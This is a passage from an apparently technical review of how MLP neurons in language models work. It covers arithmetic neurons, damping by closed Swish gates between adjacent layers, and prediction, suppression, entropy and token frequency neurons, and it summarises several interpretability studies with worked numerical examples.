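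Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, give an idea of how common each type is. They labelled neurons in Llama-3-8B that matter for addition in equations, word problems and Python code alike. For equations, about 72% of the labels are patterns or remainders, and a periodic neuron could receive many of these. Another 27% are ranges, which are harder to explain with short periods.

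Nobody seems to have tested both accounts on the same neurons. The closest experiment is again on GPT-J. Kantamneni and Tegmark selected 4,587 neurons, about 1% of the total, and replaced the input to each one's activation function with a formula. The formula combined waves with periods of 2, 5, 10 and 100 and a term that grows steadily with the numbers. The model kept roughly 75% of the performance it had with the real inputs, so periodic responses seem to explain most of what these neurons do. In Llama-3.1-8B, Kantamneni and Tegmark's representation of the sum accounted for less of the model's behaviour, which they suspect is due to its gated neurons.

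Researchers could label the 28 neurons with Nikankin and colleagues' method and then fit waves to the heuristic neurons in later layers. Weak activations deserve particular attention because a heuristic label depends only on the prompts that activate a neuron most strongly, whereas a neuron on a Fourier circle contributes to almost every sum, often with a negative activation.

There is some evidence that training builds on the circles. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) reports that fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B cleans up the layer 18 circles with periods 2, 5, 10, 20 and 50, while most circles with other short periods hardly change.

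### Where the calculation breaks down

Accuracy falls as the numbers grow. When Feucht and colleagues kept only the 28 neurons in layer 18, most of the new errors came from prompts with two large inputs. They suspect that their threshold left out neurons with long periods. On month questions, the intact model is always right when the sum is at most 12, but it is right only 68% of the time for sums from 13 to 24 and 31% for larger sums. Even when it gives the wrong month, the model has often added correctly. In 63% of swaps from these wrongly answered questions, the addition prompt produced the correct sum. Many of the errors therefore come from converting the number to a month, a step that Feucht and colleagues didn't analyse.

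Nikankin and colleagues found that plain arithmetic prompts Llama-3-8B got wrong had more matching heuristic neurons on average than prompts it got right. But those neurons added slightly less to the right answer's logit, so the errors probably happen because the neurons' combined contribution is too weak, not because heuristics are missing.

Carries are harder to explain. People add 7 and 8 by writing 5 and carrying 1. On a circle with period 20, adding 8 moves the position for 7 to the position for 15, so no separate carry is necessary. This may be why *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, didn't find one. Swaps like those in DAS at first seemed to locate a carry, but in those prompts the carry always matched the answer's tens digit. With random pairs of prompts, the swaps failed completely. One failed search doesn't rule out a carry, since the model might store it in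 a form that these swaps can't isolate.

A model that produces a long answer in pieces seems to need some way to carry. *Modular Arithmetic* (2025) identifies separate circuits for the units, tens and hundreds digits, which would have to exchange carries somehow. *The Shape of Addition* (2026) finds that many wrong digits are exactly one too low or one too high, as if the model had dropped a carry or added an extra one. *Close enough?* (2026) gives a similar explanation for errors in ten-digit sums, in which noise pushes a hidden carry signal across the boundary between two digits.

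The 28 neurons work at the last token, so they also depend on earlier parts of the model to copy the inputs there from previous tokens. For months, weekdays and hours, the amount to add reaches the last token by about layer 15, and the starting month, day or hour follows shortly before the MLP of layer 18. In Llama-3-8B, Nikankin and colleagues found three attention heads that copy the first number, the operator and the second number to the last token. Before this copying, neurons in the first layer add details to each number, such as whether it exceeds 100.

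That could explain some failures on reworded problems. Naganna and colleagues took problems that Llama-3-8B solved as code or as word problems but not as equations. They copied the activations of about 50 shared neurons per layer from the successful run into the failed one, which corrected more than 97% of the errors in addition and subtraction. Copying activations from random neurons corrected almost none. They conclude that the failures come from the state of shared neurons rather than from separate circuits. But the copied activations may already contain the answer, so the experiment doesn't show whether the failed run went wrong while copying the inputs or while adding them.

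## Many closed gates that together weaken what a layer reads

When a model solves addition problems, 28 neurons account for most of what one layer contributes. Other joint effects involve too many neurons for a short list to capture. One comes from the part of the Swish curve that lies below zero. Swish turns a gate reading of 1 into 0.73 and a gate reading of −1 into −0.27. A strengthening neuron, whose output weight points at least slightly along its linear input weight, therefore adds some of what it reads when its gate is open and subtracts a little of it when its gate is closed. Most gates in a layer are closed at any given token, so these small subtractions can together remove a large part of what the layer reads.

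### How a closed gate reverses a neuron

Gerstner and Schütze describe the reversal for single neurons. If a conditional enrichment neuron for "review" has a linear reading of 3, a gate reading of 1 makes it add 2.19 times its output weight, which strengthens "review". A gate reading of −1 makes it subtract 0.81 times that weight, which weakens "review".

An enrichment neuron whose gate also reads "review" behaves similarly. If the stream points slightly away from "review", both readings are slightly negative. The two negatives make the activation positive, so the neuron adds "review" and again counteracts what the stream holds. When their gates are closed, depletion neurons do the opposite and add a little of what they read.

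The size of the reversal depends on how far the gate is closed. Swish reaches its minimum of −0.28 at a reading of about −1.3 and is close to zero again by −6. GELU goes down only to −0.17.

### From one neuron to a whole layer

To see what many such neurons do together, add a small vector r to the normalised stream and hold the gates fixed for now. Each neuron's write changes by

Swish(g) × (w_in · r) × w_out

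where g is its gate reading. Only part of this change lies along r. If r is a random direction of length 1 in a stream with d dimensions, the average of (w_in · r) × (w_out · r) is (w_in · w_out) / d. Summed over all the neurons in the layer, the average change along r is therefore

(1/d) × Σ Swish(g) × (w_in · w_out)

For a closed strengthening neuron, Swish(g) is negative and w_in · w_out is positive, so its term is negative.

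Suppose the stream has 2,048 dimensions and the layer has 5,000 closed strengthening neurons, each with Swish(g) = −0.2 and w_in · w_out = 0.8. Each neuron removes less than 0.01% of an average direction, but together they remove 39%.

An open gate with a reading of 1 adds nearly three times as much as a closed gate at −1 subtracts, so a few open gates could cancel many closed ones. But in ten gated models, Dam and Gopalakrishnan found that between 62% and 83% of gates are closed at a given token. The neurons that would amplify most also have the gates that open least often.

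The formula above leaves out normalisation and the effect of r on the gates. Dam and Gopalakrishnan derive a full version in their October 2026 preprint, which closely matches what they measure by nudging the stream and rerunning the MLP. They find that an MLP writes against an average direction by 15% to 46% of its size, depending on the model. Closed strengthening neurons, through their linear readings, account for at least 59% of this in every gated model. The route through the gates adds about 3% in Llama-3.2-1B but nearly a third in Phi-3-mini.

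These are averages over directions. In the layers examined, between 62% and 78% of directions shrink and the rest grow, so a particular concept may lie along a direction that the layer amplifies.

### Splitting the next layer's write

If an MLP weakens much of what it reads, it should also weaken what the layer before it has just written. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other*, found that the writes of adjacent layers do partly oppose each other. Averaged over about 100,000 tokens, the cosine between one layer's write and the next layer's was typically between −0.3 and −0.15 in five of seven model families, most clearly in the first two thirds of the network. If two writes have the same length and a cosine of −0.2, the second removes a fifth of the first. Writes from layers further apart did not oppose each other on average.

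The effect may be somewhat smaller than this in their main model, Llama 3.1 8B. When Dam and Gopalakrishnan ran the released code on it, they got an average of −0.133 over the relevant layers and −0.229 for the strongest pair.

To find the cause, Dam and Gopalakrishnan ran the next layer's MLP twice at each token, once normally and once with the previous layer's write removed from its input. Let v be that write. They divide what the next layer writes along v into three parts, measured in units of v's length:

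- attention (A) is what the layer's attention heads write along v
- co-writing (C) is what its MLP writes along v when v is missing from the MLP's input
- damping (D) is how much less the MLP writes along v when v is present

next layer's write along v = A + C − D

Before measuring, they subtract each layer's average write and ignore five coordinates that are unusually large in every text, because these can dominate a cosine. The table gives averages over a range of early and middle layers.

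| Model | Attention | Co-writing | Damping | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | −0.022 | 0.275 | 0.497 | −0.244 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | −0.007 | 0.148 | 0.276 | −0.135 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.006 | 0.135 | 0.177 | −0.036 |
| Pythia-160m (no gates) | 0.036 | 0.160 | 0.361 | −0.165 |
| GPT-2 (no gates) | 0.140 | 0.179 | 0.141 | 0.178 |

Two layers cancel, by definition, when damping exceeds the other two parts combined, so the finding is how large each part is. In Llama-3.2-1B, the MLP writes against v only because v is in its input, and would write along v if it were missing. GPT-2 also damps the previous write, but its attention and co-writing outweigh the damping, which may be why Patrawala and colleagues saw no cancellation there.

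Later MLPs damp an older write at 90% to 95% of the rate for adjacent layers. But by then the layer in between has already removed part of the write, and attention has added more in the same direction. This helps explain why the cancellation is concentrated in adjacent pairs.

### What each group of neurons contributes

A layer's output is the sum of its neurons' outputs, so Dam and Gopalakrishnan could divide the damping exactly among four groups, by whether a neuron is strengthening or weakening and whether its gate is open or closed. A positive value in the table means the group weakens what the previous layer wrote, and a negative value means the group reinforces it.

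| Model | Closed strengthening | Closed weakening | Open strengthening | Open weakening | Total damping |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.531 | −0.004 | −0.045 | 0.015 | 0.497 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.217 | −0.005 | −0.057 | 0.022 | 0.177 |
| Phi-3-mini | 0.121 | −0.003 | −0.029 | 0.059 | 0.148 |
| OLMo-1B | 0.227 | −0.012 | −0.012 | 0.115 | 0.318 |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 0.142 | −0.013 | −0.058 | 0.047 | 0.118 |

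Across the ten gated models, closed strengthening neurons supply from 71% (OLMo-1B) to 140% (TinyLlama-1.1B) of the damping. A share can exceed 100% because open strengthening neurons have the opposite effect. Closed strengthening neurons dominate partly because there are so many of them, since most neurons in these layers are strengthening and most gates are closed.

Open weakening neurons offset open strengthening ones to very different degrees across models. In Qwen2.5-0.5B the two nearly cancel, at 0.044 and −0.049. In Mistral-7B the weakening neurons remove less than half of what the strengthening ones add back, while in OLMo-1B they remove almost ten times as much. Closed weakening neurons contribute almost nothing in any model.

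This directly measures functional classes acting together, both within a class and against one another. The neurons combine only by addition. Membership also changes from token to token, because a strengthening neuron that weakens the stream at one token reinforces it at the next if its gate opens. Even removing the previous layer's write flips 9% to 13% of the gates, though mostly in neurons with small activations.

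Closed strengthening neurons also supply much of the co-writing, for instance 0.242 of the 0.275 in Llama-3.2-1B. Co-writing and damping rise together across the gated models, with a correlation of 0.81, but Dam and Gopalakrishnan do not establish why. One possibility is that the previous layer's write already points partly against the rest of the stream, so neurons that weaken the rest would write along v without reading v.

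### The same effect from opposite weights

Models without gated neurons produce a similar damping effect with neurons of the opposite kind. In Pythia-160m, these are active neurons whose output weights oppose their input weights. When an ungated neuron's input changes slightly, its activation changes in proportion to the slope of its activation function. That slope is positive over most of its range, so the weights must be opposed to counteract the change. In a gated neuron, a change in the linear reading is multiplied by Swish(g), which is negative when the gate is closed, so aligned weights counteract the change.

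During training, OLMo-1B's main source of damping changed from open weakening neurons to closed strengthening neurons. The cosine between adjacent writes first turned negative between 33 and 64 billion tokens. At that stage, the average damping was 0.112, and open weakening neurons supplied 0.109 of it. By 3 trillion tokens, closed strengthening neurons were the largest source, supplying 0.165. Co-writing hardly changed over the run, while the damping of the previous write grew from 0.004 to 0.304. TinyLlama-1.1B relied mostly on closed strengthening neurons from its earliest available checkpoint.

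The sign of a neuron's alignment therefore doesn't show whether the neuron usually strengthens or weakens the stream. This complicates Gerstner and Schütze's proposal that enrichment neurons build up related concepts in the early and middle layers. Both descriptions could be right if these neurons add related concepts at the few tokens where their gates open and subtract a little at most other tokens.

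Weakening neurons may also have effects that don't show up in the average. According to Dam and Gopalakrishnan, the 2026 paper on weakening neurons by Gerstner, AlQabeh, Inui and Schütze found that these neurons have a strong effect when their gate values are negative. This need not conflict with their near-zero share of the damping, because a few neurons could matter a great deal for certain predictions and still barely affect an average over thousands of neurons and all directions. One closed gate can have a specific effect, as in the neuron that promotes "again" when both of its readings are negative.

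### Do layers propose and reject?

Patrawala and colleagues interpret the cancellation differently. They suggest that a layer writes several candidate features and that the next layer, which can use attention to gather more context, removes the wrong ones. At the token "202" in "1,808,202", for example, a layer might write "hundred", "thousand" and "million", and the next layer might remove all but "million". They say they don't explicitly test this hypothesis, but several of their results seem to support it.

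The next layer responds to what the previous layer wrote. Doubling the previous layer's write in the stream made the next layer oppose it more. Removing the write often made the next layer write along the missing direction, which looks like compensation. General damping predicts the same pattern. In Llama-3.2-1B, removing the write from the MLP's input also removes the damping, which leaves only attention and co-writing. Their sum is positive, about 0.25, so the layer seems to compensate even though nothing in it has to detect that the write is missing.

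Patrawala and colleagues also concluded that the next layer removes some parts of the write and reinforces others, rather than shrinking everything equally. They approximated the layer as a linear function of its input and found directions in which it responds to a small change by writing λ times that change. A λ of −1 removes the change completely, 0 leaves it alone and 0.5 increases it by half. Among the 50 directions that held most of the previous write, the values of λ clustered around −1 and 0.5.

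Dam and Gopalakrishnan repeated this analysis on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, with the same text and method of choosing tokens and layers. They added two comparisons, a random direction and what the same earlier layer wrote at a different token. For the original and each comparison, the table describes the 50 directions that hold most of it and the layer's overall response.

| What the next layer reads | Mostly removed (λ below −0.75) | Amplified (λ above 0.25) | Overall response |
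|---|---|---|---|
| Previous layer's write at this token | 37% | 29% | −0.339 |
| Previous layer's write at another token | 41% | 16% | −0.350 |
| Random direction | 18% | 8% | −0.306 |

The layer opposes the current token's own proposals slightly less than another token's, whereas a layer that rejects wrong proposals for the current token would be expected to oppose them more. The same pattern holds in all ten gated models for the MLP's damping. The MLP damps a token's own previous write 88% to 99% as much as the same layer's write at another token of the document. Its damping of the token's own write is within 9% of its damping of a random direction in nine of the models, and 20% higher in Phi-3-mini.

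The choice of cases also explains part of the original contrast. Patrawala and colleagues compared two groups of tokens, those where adjacent layers cancel and those where they don't, and only the first group showed the two clusters. At the tokens without cancellation, the layer responded less to all three kinds of direction, so the two groups differ in how strongly the layer weakens what it reads in general.

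Together, these comparisons make adjacent-layer cancellation weak evidence that a model is rejecting particular features, but they don't rule out all selectivity. The next layer amplifies 29% of the main directions in a token's own write, compared with 16% in another token's, and the same gap appears in most of the other models. This could mean that the layer selectively reinforces what suits the current context. The tests also compare whole writes, so they could miss a single rejected feature. Dam and Gopalakrishnan acknowledge that testing for this would require a dictionary of features.

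Some of the original evidence also remains unexplained. Patrawala and colleagues counted how many adjacent pairs of layers have a cosine of −0.1 or lower at each token. In Llama 3.1 8B, a line break averages 12.4 such pairs, compared with 7.6 for "sustainability". Numbers, dates and punctuation generally score high, and the count rises by about one for every thousand tokens of preceding text. Patrawala and colleagues take this as a sign that correction depends on context. Dam and Gopalakrishnan find that tokens with a larger contribution from closed gates cancel more, even after accounting for punctuation, numbers and word frequency. But they don't explain why line breaks and numbers cancel so often.

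### Removing the negative region

To test whether closed gates cause the cancellation, Dam and Gopalakrishnan continued training Qwen2.5-0.5B on another 249 million tokens while gradually scaling the negative part of Swish down to zero. They also trained a control model on the same batches with Swish unchanged. They ran the experiment with three orderings of the batches, and the results agreed closely.

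| | Before | Negative region removed | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine between adjacent writes | −0.184 | +0.021 | −0.170 |
| Damping | 0.336 | −0.002 | 0.320 |
| Co-writing | 0.208 | 0.082 | 0.202 |
| Loss, in nats | 2.685 | 2.888 | 2.723 |

Closed gates can't contribute anything without the negative region, so the loss of their share of the damping was guaranteed. It is more informative that the model's open weakening neurons took over only a small part of the damping during the 118 million tokens of training after the region disappeared. A single run with Llama-3.2-1B gave the same result, with the cosine rising from −0.222 to +0.148, compared with −0.181 in the control.

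A milder intervention that needs no training supports the same conclusion. Dam and Gopalakrishnan set the smallest half of all gate values, most of which belonged to closed gates, to zero. Damping fell to between 74% and 89% of its normal level in the ten models. When they instead zeroed enough open gates to harm the predictions as much, damping stayed within 2% of normal.

Removing the region in Qwen raised the loss by 0.165 nats relative to the control, so the model gave the right token about 15% less probability on a typical prediction. In Llama-3.2-1B the increase was 0.341 nats. These increases don't show that damping is useful, because the original models had learned to work with the negative region, and the region may also do other things. The gap in Qwen was also still narrowing when training ended.

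When models were trained from scratch, though, those with no negative region had only 32% as much damping as matching models with ordinary Swish, and their loss was practically the same (3.439 against 3.441). But these models are so small, at 51 million parameters, and were trained on so little text that adjacent layers don't cancel in either version. With only two runs of each, a loss difference of less than about 0.01 nats could also have gone unnoticed.

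No one has connected the damping to a particular behaviour either, whereas removing six neurons is known to make Llama choose "crucial" after "an". The higher loss shows that predictions get worse overall, but not which ones. A natural next step would be to measure the change in loss separately for different kinds of prediction, such as verb agreement or recalled facts.

How far the result extends is also uncertain. Dam and Gopalakrishnan's main comparison includes no model above 8 billion parameters, and most of their measurements use sixteen short documents, although a second set of texts gave nearly the same values. Neither of the two mixture-of-experts models they examined shows cancellation. OLMoE-1B-7B has damping, but it is weaker than the model's co-writing. In OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, which they measured separately, the MLPs don't damp the previous write, and every layer reinforces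 the one before it.

### Why so many gates are closed

The damping depends on most gates being closed at any moment. Tuomi (2026), in *Transformer MLP Gate Thresholds Are Couplings to a Carried Reference Direction*, offers an explanation for why they are. Averaging the normalised stream over many tokens of ordinary text gives a vector that Tuomi calls the reference. It is almost the same whichever documents go into the average. Each neuron's reading of it sets a resting level, from which the rest of the stream moves the neuron up or down:

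resting level = w · reference + b

In Phi-2, a model with 2.7 billion parameters and ungated GELU neurons, the median resting level is −1.57 in layer 6 and −1.19 in layer 28. In the middle layers, the reference contributes about 50 times as much to the resting level as the constant b, which one might expect to set the threshold.

Tuomi tested the idea by removing the part of the stream along the average direction just before layer 10. The share of activations above 0.5 rose from about 1% to 10%. Removing an equal amount along a random direction raised it by only 0.15 percentage points. When Tuomi instead moved the removed part onto a random direction, keeping the stream roughly the same length, nearly as many neurons switched on as when the part was missing, so a large constant in the stream isn't enough to keep neurons off.

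Edits like these could put the model in a state that never occurs naturally, so Tuomi also tried a prompt that repeats one token over and over. The repetition makes the normalisation divisor much larger, which shrinks the reference. In layer 24, the share of positive activations rose from 9% to 79%.

The result also holds for gated neurons. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, whose gates have no constant b, removing the reference in one middle layer raised the share of open gates by 30 percentage points, and doubling it lowered the share by 8 points. The paper is a single-author preprint, and most of its further tests use only Phi-2, but the basic effect also appeared in Pythia-1.4B.

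Many parts of the model build the reference together. In nearly every layer of Phi-2, the average attention write and the average MLP write both point partly along it, so the layers reinforce one another in this direction. This may help explain why Microsoft's Phi models are an exception to the cancellation results. Patrawala and colleagues found no cancellation in them, and Dam and Gopalakrishnan measured an average cosine of +0.083 between adjacent writes in Phi-3-mini. The cosine fell to −0.052 once they subtracted each layer's average write and ignored the five large coordinates. Adjacent layers can evidently reinforce what all tokens share while cancelling part of what differs between them.

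If the reference keeps gates closed and closed gates cause the damping, weakening the reference should reduce the damping. Researchers could check this in Qwen2.5-1.5B by scaling the reference down in small steps and measuring at each step how much of the previous layer's write the MLP removes.

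## Neurons that raise, lower and calibrate a prediction

Closed gates weaken much of a layer's input, whichever words that input makes more likely. Late layers also contain neurons that act directly on the prediction. Prediction neurons raise the logits of a small set of tokens and suppression neurons lower them, while entropy and token frequency neurons change how confident the whole prediction is. All four types change the same logits, so they can oppose or rescale one another's effects even when none receives another's output.

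### Raising and lowering the same tokens

Gurnee and colleagues identified prediction and suppression neurons from the cosines between each neuron's output weight and every token's unembedding direction. For both kinds of neuron, a few tokens have cosines far from the rest, which gives the distribution a high kurtosis. The skew is positive for prediction neurons and negative for suppression neurons.

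In five GPT2-medium models with different random starting weights, prediction neurons become more common from about the middle of the network onwards. At the very end, the balance shifts abruptly towards suppression neurons. Gurnee and colleagues found largely the same pattern in five Pythia models, which use separate matrices to embed input tokens and to score possible next tokens, so GPT-2's use of one matrix for both probably doesn't explain the pattern.

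GPT2-medium has several neurons of each kind for the same tokens, such as years. Gurnee and colleagues grouped these neurons' activations by the token that came next, and found that neurons that suppress years are active far more often when the next token is a year. They infer that these neurons act where a year is plausible but not certain. They think the model combines many imperfect estimates of whether a year comes next, as an ensemble does.

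A neuron that lowers the probability of the right answer can still improve predictions. Suppose a year follows 70% of the time in a certain kind of context, but the prediction neurons alone would give years a probability of 0.95. With "year" and "not a year" as the only outcomes, the average loss is 0.93 nats. If suppression neurons lower the log-odds of a year by 2.1, the probability falls to 0.70 and the average loss to 0.61 nats.

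The evidence that the two kinds work together comes from weights and average activations. Gurnee and colleagues didn't remove them together or report how often both are active at the same token. One could test the connection by removing the prediction neurons for year tokens in earlier layers and measuring whether the suppression neurons become less active. If they do, they depend on the earlier neurons' output; otherwise, both kinds probably respond separately to the same context.

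Gated neurons are harder to label. Gerstner and Schütze point out that reversing both w_in and w_out leaves such a neuron's behaviour unchanged, but the reversal also flips the skew. Researchers therefore need the sign of the activation as well as the weights to tell prediction neurons from suppression neurons. The negative cosines between w_in and w_out in the last layers of gated models are only a loose parallel to suppression, because they concern what a neuron reads, not which tokens it makes less likely. Closer evidence comes from Llama-3.1-8B, where about a fifth of the labelled communities suppress tokens, mostly in the last layer examined.

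### How entropy neurons flatten a prediction

One neuron in the last layer of GPT2-medium has some of the largest weights in the model, yet its direct effect on the logits varies less across the vocabulary than any other neuron's. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so this direct effect barely changes the prediction. Training penalised large weights, which suggests that this neuron's weights are useful in some other way. Gurnee and colleagues called it an entropy neuron and proposed that it works through the final normalisation.

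Stolfo and colleagues worked out the mechanism by studying six such neurons in GPT-2 Small. They split the unembedding matrix into perpendicular directions, each with a singular value that measures how strongly the direction affects the logits. About a dozen of the 768 directions have singular values close to zero. Together these directions form what the researchers call the effective null space, and the six neurons write almost entirely into it.

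Let x be the stream without the neuron's write, s the final divisor and U the unembedding matrix. Leaving out constants, the logits are U · x / s. The neuron adds a × w_out, which changes the divisor to s′:

new logits = U · (x + a × w_out) / s′ ≈ (s / s′) × old logits

The approximation holds because U · w_out is close to zero. If the write is perpendicular to x, then

s′ / s = √(1 + (length of the write / length of x)²)

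If x has length 12 and the neuron adds a perpendicular vector of length 16, the new length is 20, so every logit shrinks to 0.6 of its former value.

| Candidate | Logit before | Probability before | Logit after | Probability after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "review" | 5 | 0.87 | 3.0 | 0.72 |
| "article" | 3 | 0.12 | 1.8 | 0.22 |
| "essay" | 1 | 0.02 | 0.6 | 0.07 |

The ranking stays the same, but the distribution is flatter. Its entropy, which measures how spread out it is, rises from 0.44 to 0.75 nats. If "review" is right, the loss rises from 0.14 to 0.33. If "essay" is right, it falls from 4.14 to 2.73. The neuron therefore increases the loss a little when the model's prediction is good and reduces it much more when the prediction is bad.

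Two neurons can also oppose each other in this way. In GPT2-medium, Gurnee and colleagues found a neuron one layer earlier whose output weight has a cosine of −0.886 with the entropy neuron's. Raising its activation shrinks the divisor and sharpens the prediction. In the example above, a write of length 7 against the entropy neuron's write of length 16 would leave 9. The total length would then be 15, and the logits would be 0.8 rather than 0.6 of their original size.

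### Separating the direct effect from normalisation

The ablations that Stolfo and colleagues ran with the final divisor free to change, and then with it fixed, give a neuron's total and direct effects, measured as average absolute changes in the loss. The share that passes through normalisation is

share = 1 − direct effect / total effect

In the example with "review", holding the divisor fixed leaves the logits at 5, 3 and 1 with or without the neuron, so the direct effect is zero and the share is 1. For real entropy neurons, the share is about 80% in GPT-2 Small, LLaMA2 7B and Phi-2, but only 30% to 40% in Pythia and Gemma. LLaMA2 and Gemma have gated neurons, so entropy neurons occur in that design as well as the older one.

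The share doesn't strictly divide the effect between the two routes, because they can work against each other. If a removal raises the loss by 0.3 through normalisation and lowers it by 0.1 directly, the total effect is 0.2 and the share is 0.5, even though the effect through normalisation is three times as large as the direct one.

Dropout during training may explain some of the variation. Stolfo and colleagues compared two versions of Pythia 160M that differ only in dropout, and the unembedding matrix has a more pronounced null space in the version trained with dropout. That would give entropy neurons more room to write, though the comparison didn't examine the neurons themselves.

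### What activates an entropy neuron

The strongest entropy neuron in GPT-2 Small, number 2378 in the last layer, is especially active in repeated text. Stolfo and colleagues took 100-token passages and repeated each one. The model predicts the second copy with high confidence because induction heads copy what followed the first time. When the researchers capped neuron 2378 at its average activation from the first copy, the entropy of the predictions fell by up to 70%. In natural text with repeated six-token phrases, it fell by up to 20%.

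They also switched off induction heads by making them attend only to the first token of the text. Switching off the strongest one cut the neuron's average activation from about 9 to about 4, and switching off two more brought it close to its level on the first copy. So the same heads lead to both the confident prediction and the neuron activity that moderates it.

This influence seems to be mostly indirect. Switching the heads off lowered the entropy neurons' activations, even though the heads' direct contributions to those neurons were often negative. MLP layers 8 to 10 and an attention head in the last layer contribute strongly to the neurons and may pass on the heads' signal. When Stolfo and colleagues replaced the strongest head's output with its average over repeated text, neuron 2378 kept most of its activation, at about 8. The neuron therefore seems to respond more to a general sign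 of repetition than to the particular token the head copies.

### Token frequency neurons

A model that has no idea what comes next does best to predict each token in proportion to how often it occurs. Stolfo and colleagues checked this in Pythia 410M, whose training text is public. The less confident the model was, the closer its predictions came to the overall token frequencies. They then looked for neurons that move predictions along this direction, which they defined as

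v(t) = log frequency of t − average log frequency over the vocabulary

They fixed each neuron at its average and compared the logits before (L₁) and after (L₂). To find how much of the effect depends on v, they restored the part of the logits that lies along it:

adjusted logits = L₂ + ((L₁ − L₂) · v / ‖v‖²) × v

If this undoes much of the change in the loss, the neuron works largely by raising or lowering tokens according to their frequency. The last layers of Pythia 410M, Pythia 1B and GPT-2 Small all contain such neurons. In GPT-2 Small, though, entropy neurons have more influence than these neurons do on how far predictions are from the token frequencies.

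Neuron 417 in the last layer of Pythia 410M brings predictions closer to the overall token frequencies by lowering the probability of common tokens and raising that of rare ones. Stolfo and colleagues conclude that the model otherwise gives common tokens more probability than their frequency justifies.

The effect on confidence also depends on which token is already ahead. Suppose a neuron raises a rare token's logit by 1 relative to a common token's. If the common token leads by 2, its probability drops from 0.88 to 0.73 and the prediction becomes less confident. If the rare token leads by 2, its probability rises from 0.88 to 0.95. This may be why neuron 417 raises entropy on correct predictions in ordinary text but lowers it in repeated passages.

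### What each class depends on

An entropy neuron only has an effect if the logits differ. If three candidates each have a logit of 1, shrinking the logits to 0.6 leaves each with a probability of one third. Other components must therefore write a prediction before the neuron can flatten it.

If "review" and "article" start with equal logits, a prediction neuron alone might give "review" a lead of 2. An entropy neuron that multiplies logits by 0.6 would alone leave the lead at zero, and the two neurons together would give a lead of 1.2. The interaction term used earlier is then 1.2 − 2 − 0 + 0 = −0.8. Redundant neurons also have a negative interaction, but these two can't replace each other, so a negative value can instead mean that one neuron scales down the other's effect.

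| Class | Change in the logits | What it needs from other components |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction | Raises a small set of tokens | Signs in the stream that the set fits |
| Suppression | Lowers a small set of tokens | Apparently, signs that the set is plausible |
| Entropy | Multiplies all differences by one factor | Differences to multiply |
| Token frequency | Shifts each token by its log frequency | Other logits, which determine whether the result is flatter or sharper |

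### When the context contradicts stored knowledge

Because entropy neurons are active in repeated text, they might also limit how readily a model copies a false statement. *Context Copying Modulation* (Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues, 2025) tested this on five models, including the gated Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B. A typical prompt is "Paris is the capital of Italy. Paris is the capital of". The model can answer from the context ("Italy"), answer from stored knowledge ("France") or give another answer.

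Tighidet and colleagues chose last-layer neurons that write into the null space and affect the logits evenly. They didn't require large weights, because the entropy neurons in Llama-3-8B have smaller output weights than other neurons. This gave groups of 12 neurons in Phi-1.5 and about 10 in Llama-3-8B. They fixed the neurons in each group at their average activations and compared the result with 100 random groups of the same size from the same layer. The table gives the averages for these random groups in brackets.

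| Model | All answers that changed source | "Neither" answers that switched to the context | Stored answers that switched to the context |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.3% | 3.3% (0.4%) | 0.0% (1.2%) |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.1% | 2.0% (0.7%) | 0.0% (0.3%) |
| Phi-1.5 | 1.0% | 2.5% (0.3%) | 0.4% (0.2%) |
| Mistral-7B | 0.5% | 0.0% (0.3%) | 2.2% (0.6%) |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.5% | 6.2% (0.2%) | 0.5% (0.9%) |

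Tighidet and colleagues conclude that entropy neurons suppress copying from the context. In every model, ablating these neurons changed at most 1% of answers, though this was more than for at least 91% of the random groups of neurons. In four models, the clearest shift was from answers that matched neither the context nor the model's stored knowledge to answers from the context. Only Phi-1.5 and Mistral-7B switched from stored answers to the context more often than they did with random groups.

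The measure also misses the main effect of entropy neurons, which is to multiply all logits by one factor. The models always gave their top-ranked token, and this scaling can't change which token ranks first. In Llama and Mistral, whose final normalisation adds no constant, the changed answers must come from the small part of the neurons' output that reaches the logits directly. The probability of the context's answer would be a better measure, because it changes even when the ranking doesn't.

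Fixing the neurons near the top of their normal ranges had a much larger effect in Llama-3-8B, where 99.5% of answers changed source, compared with only 2.3% in Mistral-7B. In Llama, the group can therefore change the source of nearly every answer when all its members are highly active at once, but they aren't normally in that state on these prompts.

### Neurons for rare tokens

In *Emergent Specialization*, Liu, Wang and Li (2025) looked for last-layer neurons that matter for rare words in GPT-2 and Pythia models. They fixed one neuron at a time at its average value and measured the absolute change in loss on English words from the less frequent half of the vocabulary. They then ranked the neurons by this effect. In the middle of the ranking, the effect falls as a power of the rank. In Pythia-410M, the top 1.7% of neurons lie above that curve, on what the paper calls a plateau, which emerged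 gradually during training.

Some of these neurons make rare tokens more likely and others make them less likely. Liu and colleagues describe them as a coordinated subnetwork whose members are active together. They report an average cosine similarity of 0.41 between the activations of neurons with the same effect, compared with 0.03 for random neurons.

But the correlations in the paper's appendix are very weak, from 0.004 to 0.052 within the two groups and from −0.007 to 0.017 among random neurons. In GPT2-Large, random neurons correlate more with each other than the neurons that promote rare tokens do. Two neurons can have a high cosine without being correlated if their activations are always positive. For example, if one neuron's activations on four tokens are 1, 2, 1 and 2, and another's are 1, 1, 2 and 2, the cosine is 0.9 but the correlation is zero. Correlation is the better test of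 whether neurons rise and fall together, and here it gives little support for coordination.

The ranking may also include entropy neurons. In the example with three candidates, flattening the prediction changed the loss by 1.41 when the correct token was the unlikely "essay", but by only 0.19 when it was "review". A neuron that affects all tokens alike could therefore seem to specialise in rare ones. Liu and Wang (2025) give some evidence against this explanation in *Distributed Specialization*. They studied several model families and report that the plateau is absent for common tokens.

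*Emergent Specialization* still describes the activity of these neurons as coordinated, because it varies along fewer dimensions than that of other neurons, but found no separate clusters. Liu (2025), in *No Clustering, No Routing*, also found no clusters in GPT-2 XL and Pythia, and no attention heads that favour these neurons. The safest reading is that many last-layer neurons strongly affect rare tokens. *Emergent Specialization* doesn't test whether they work as a group, which would require removing several together and comparing the damage with the sum of the damage from removing each one alone.

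### Consensus and exception neurons in GPT-2

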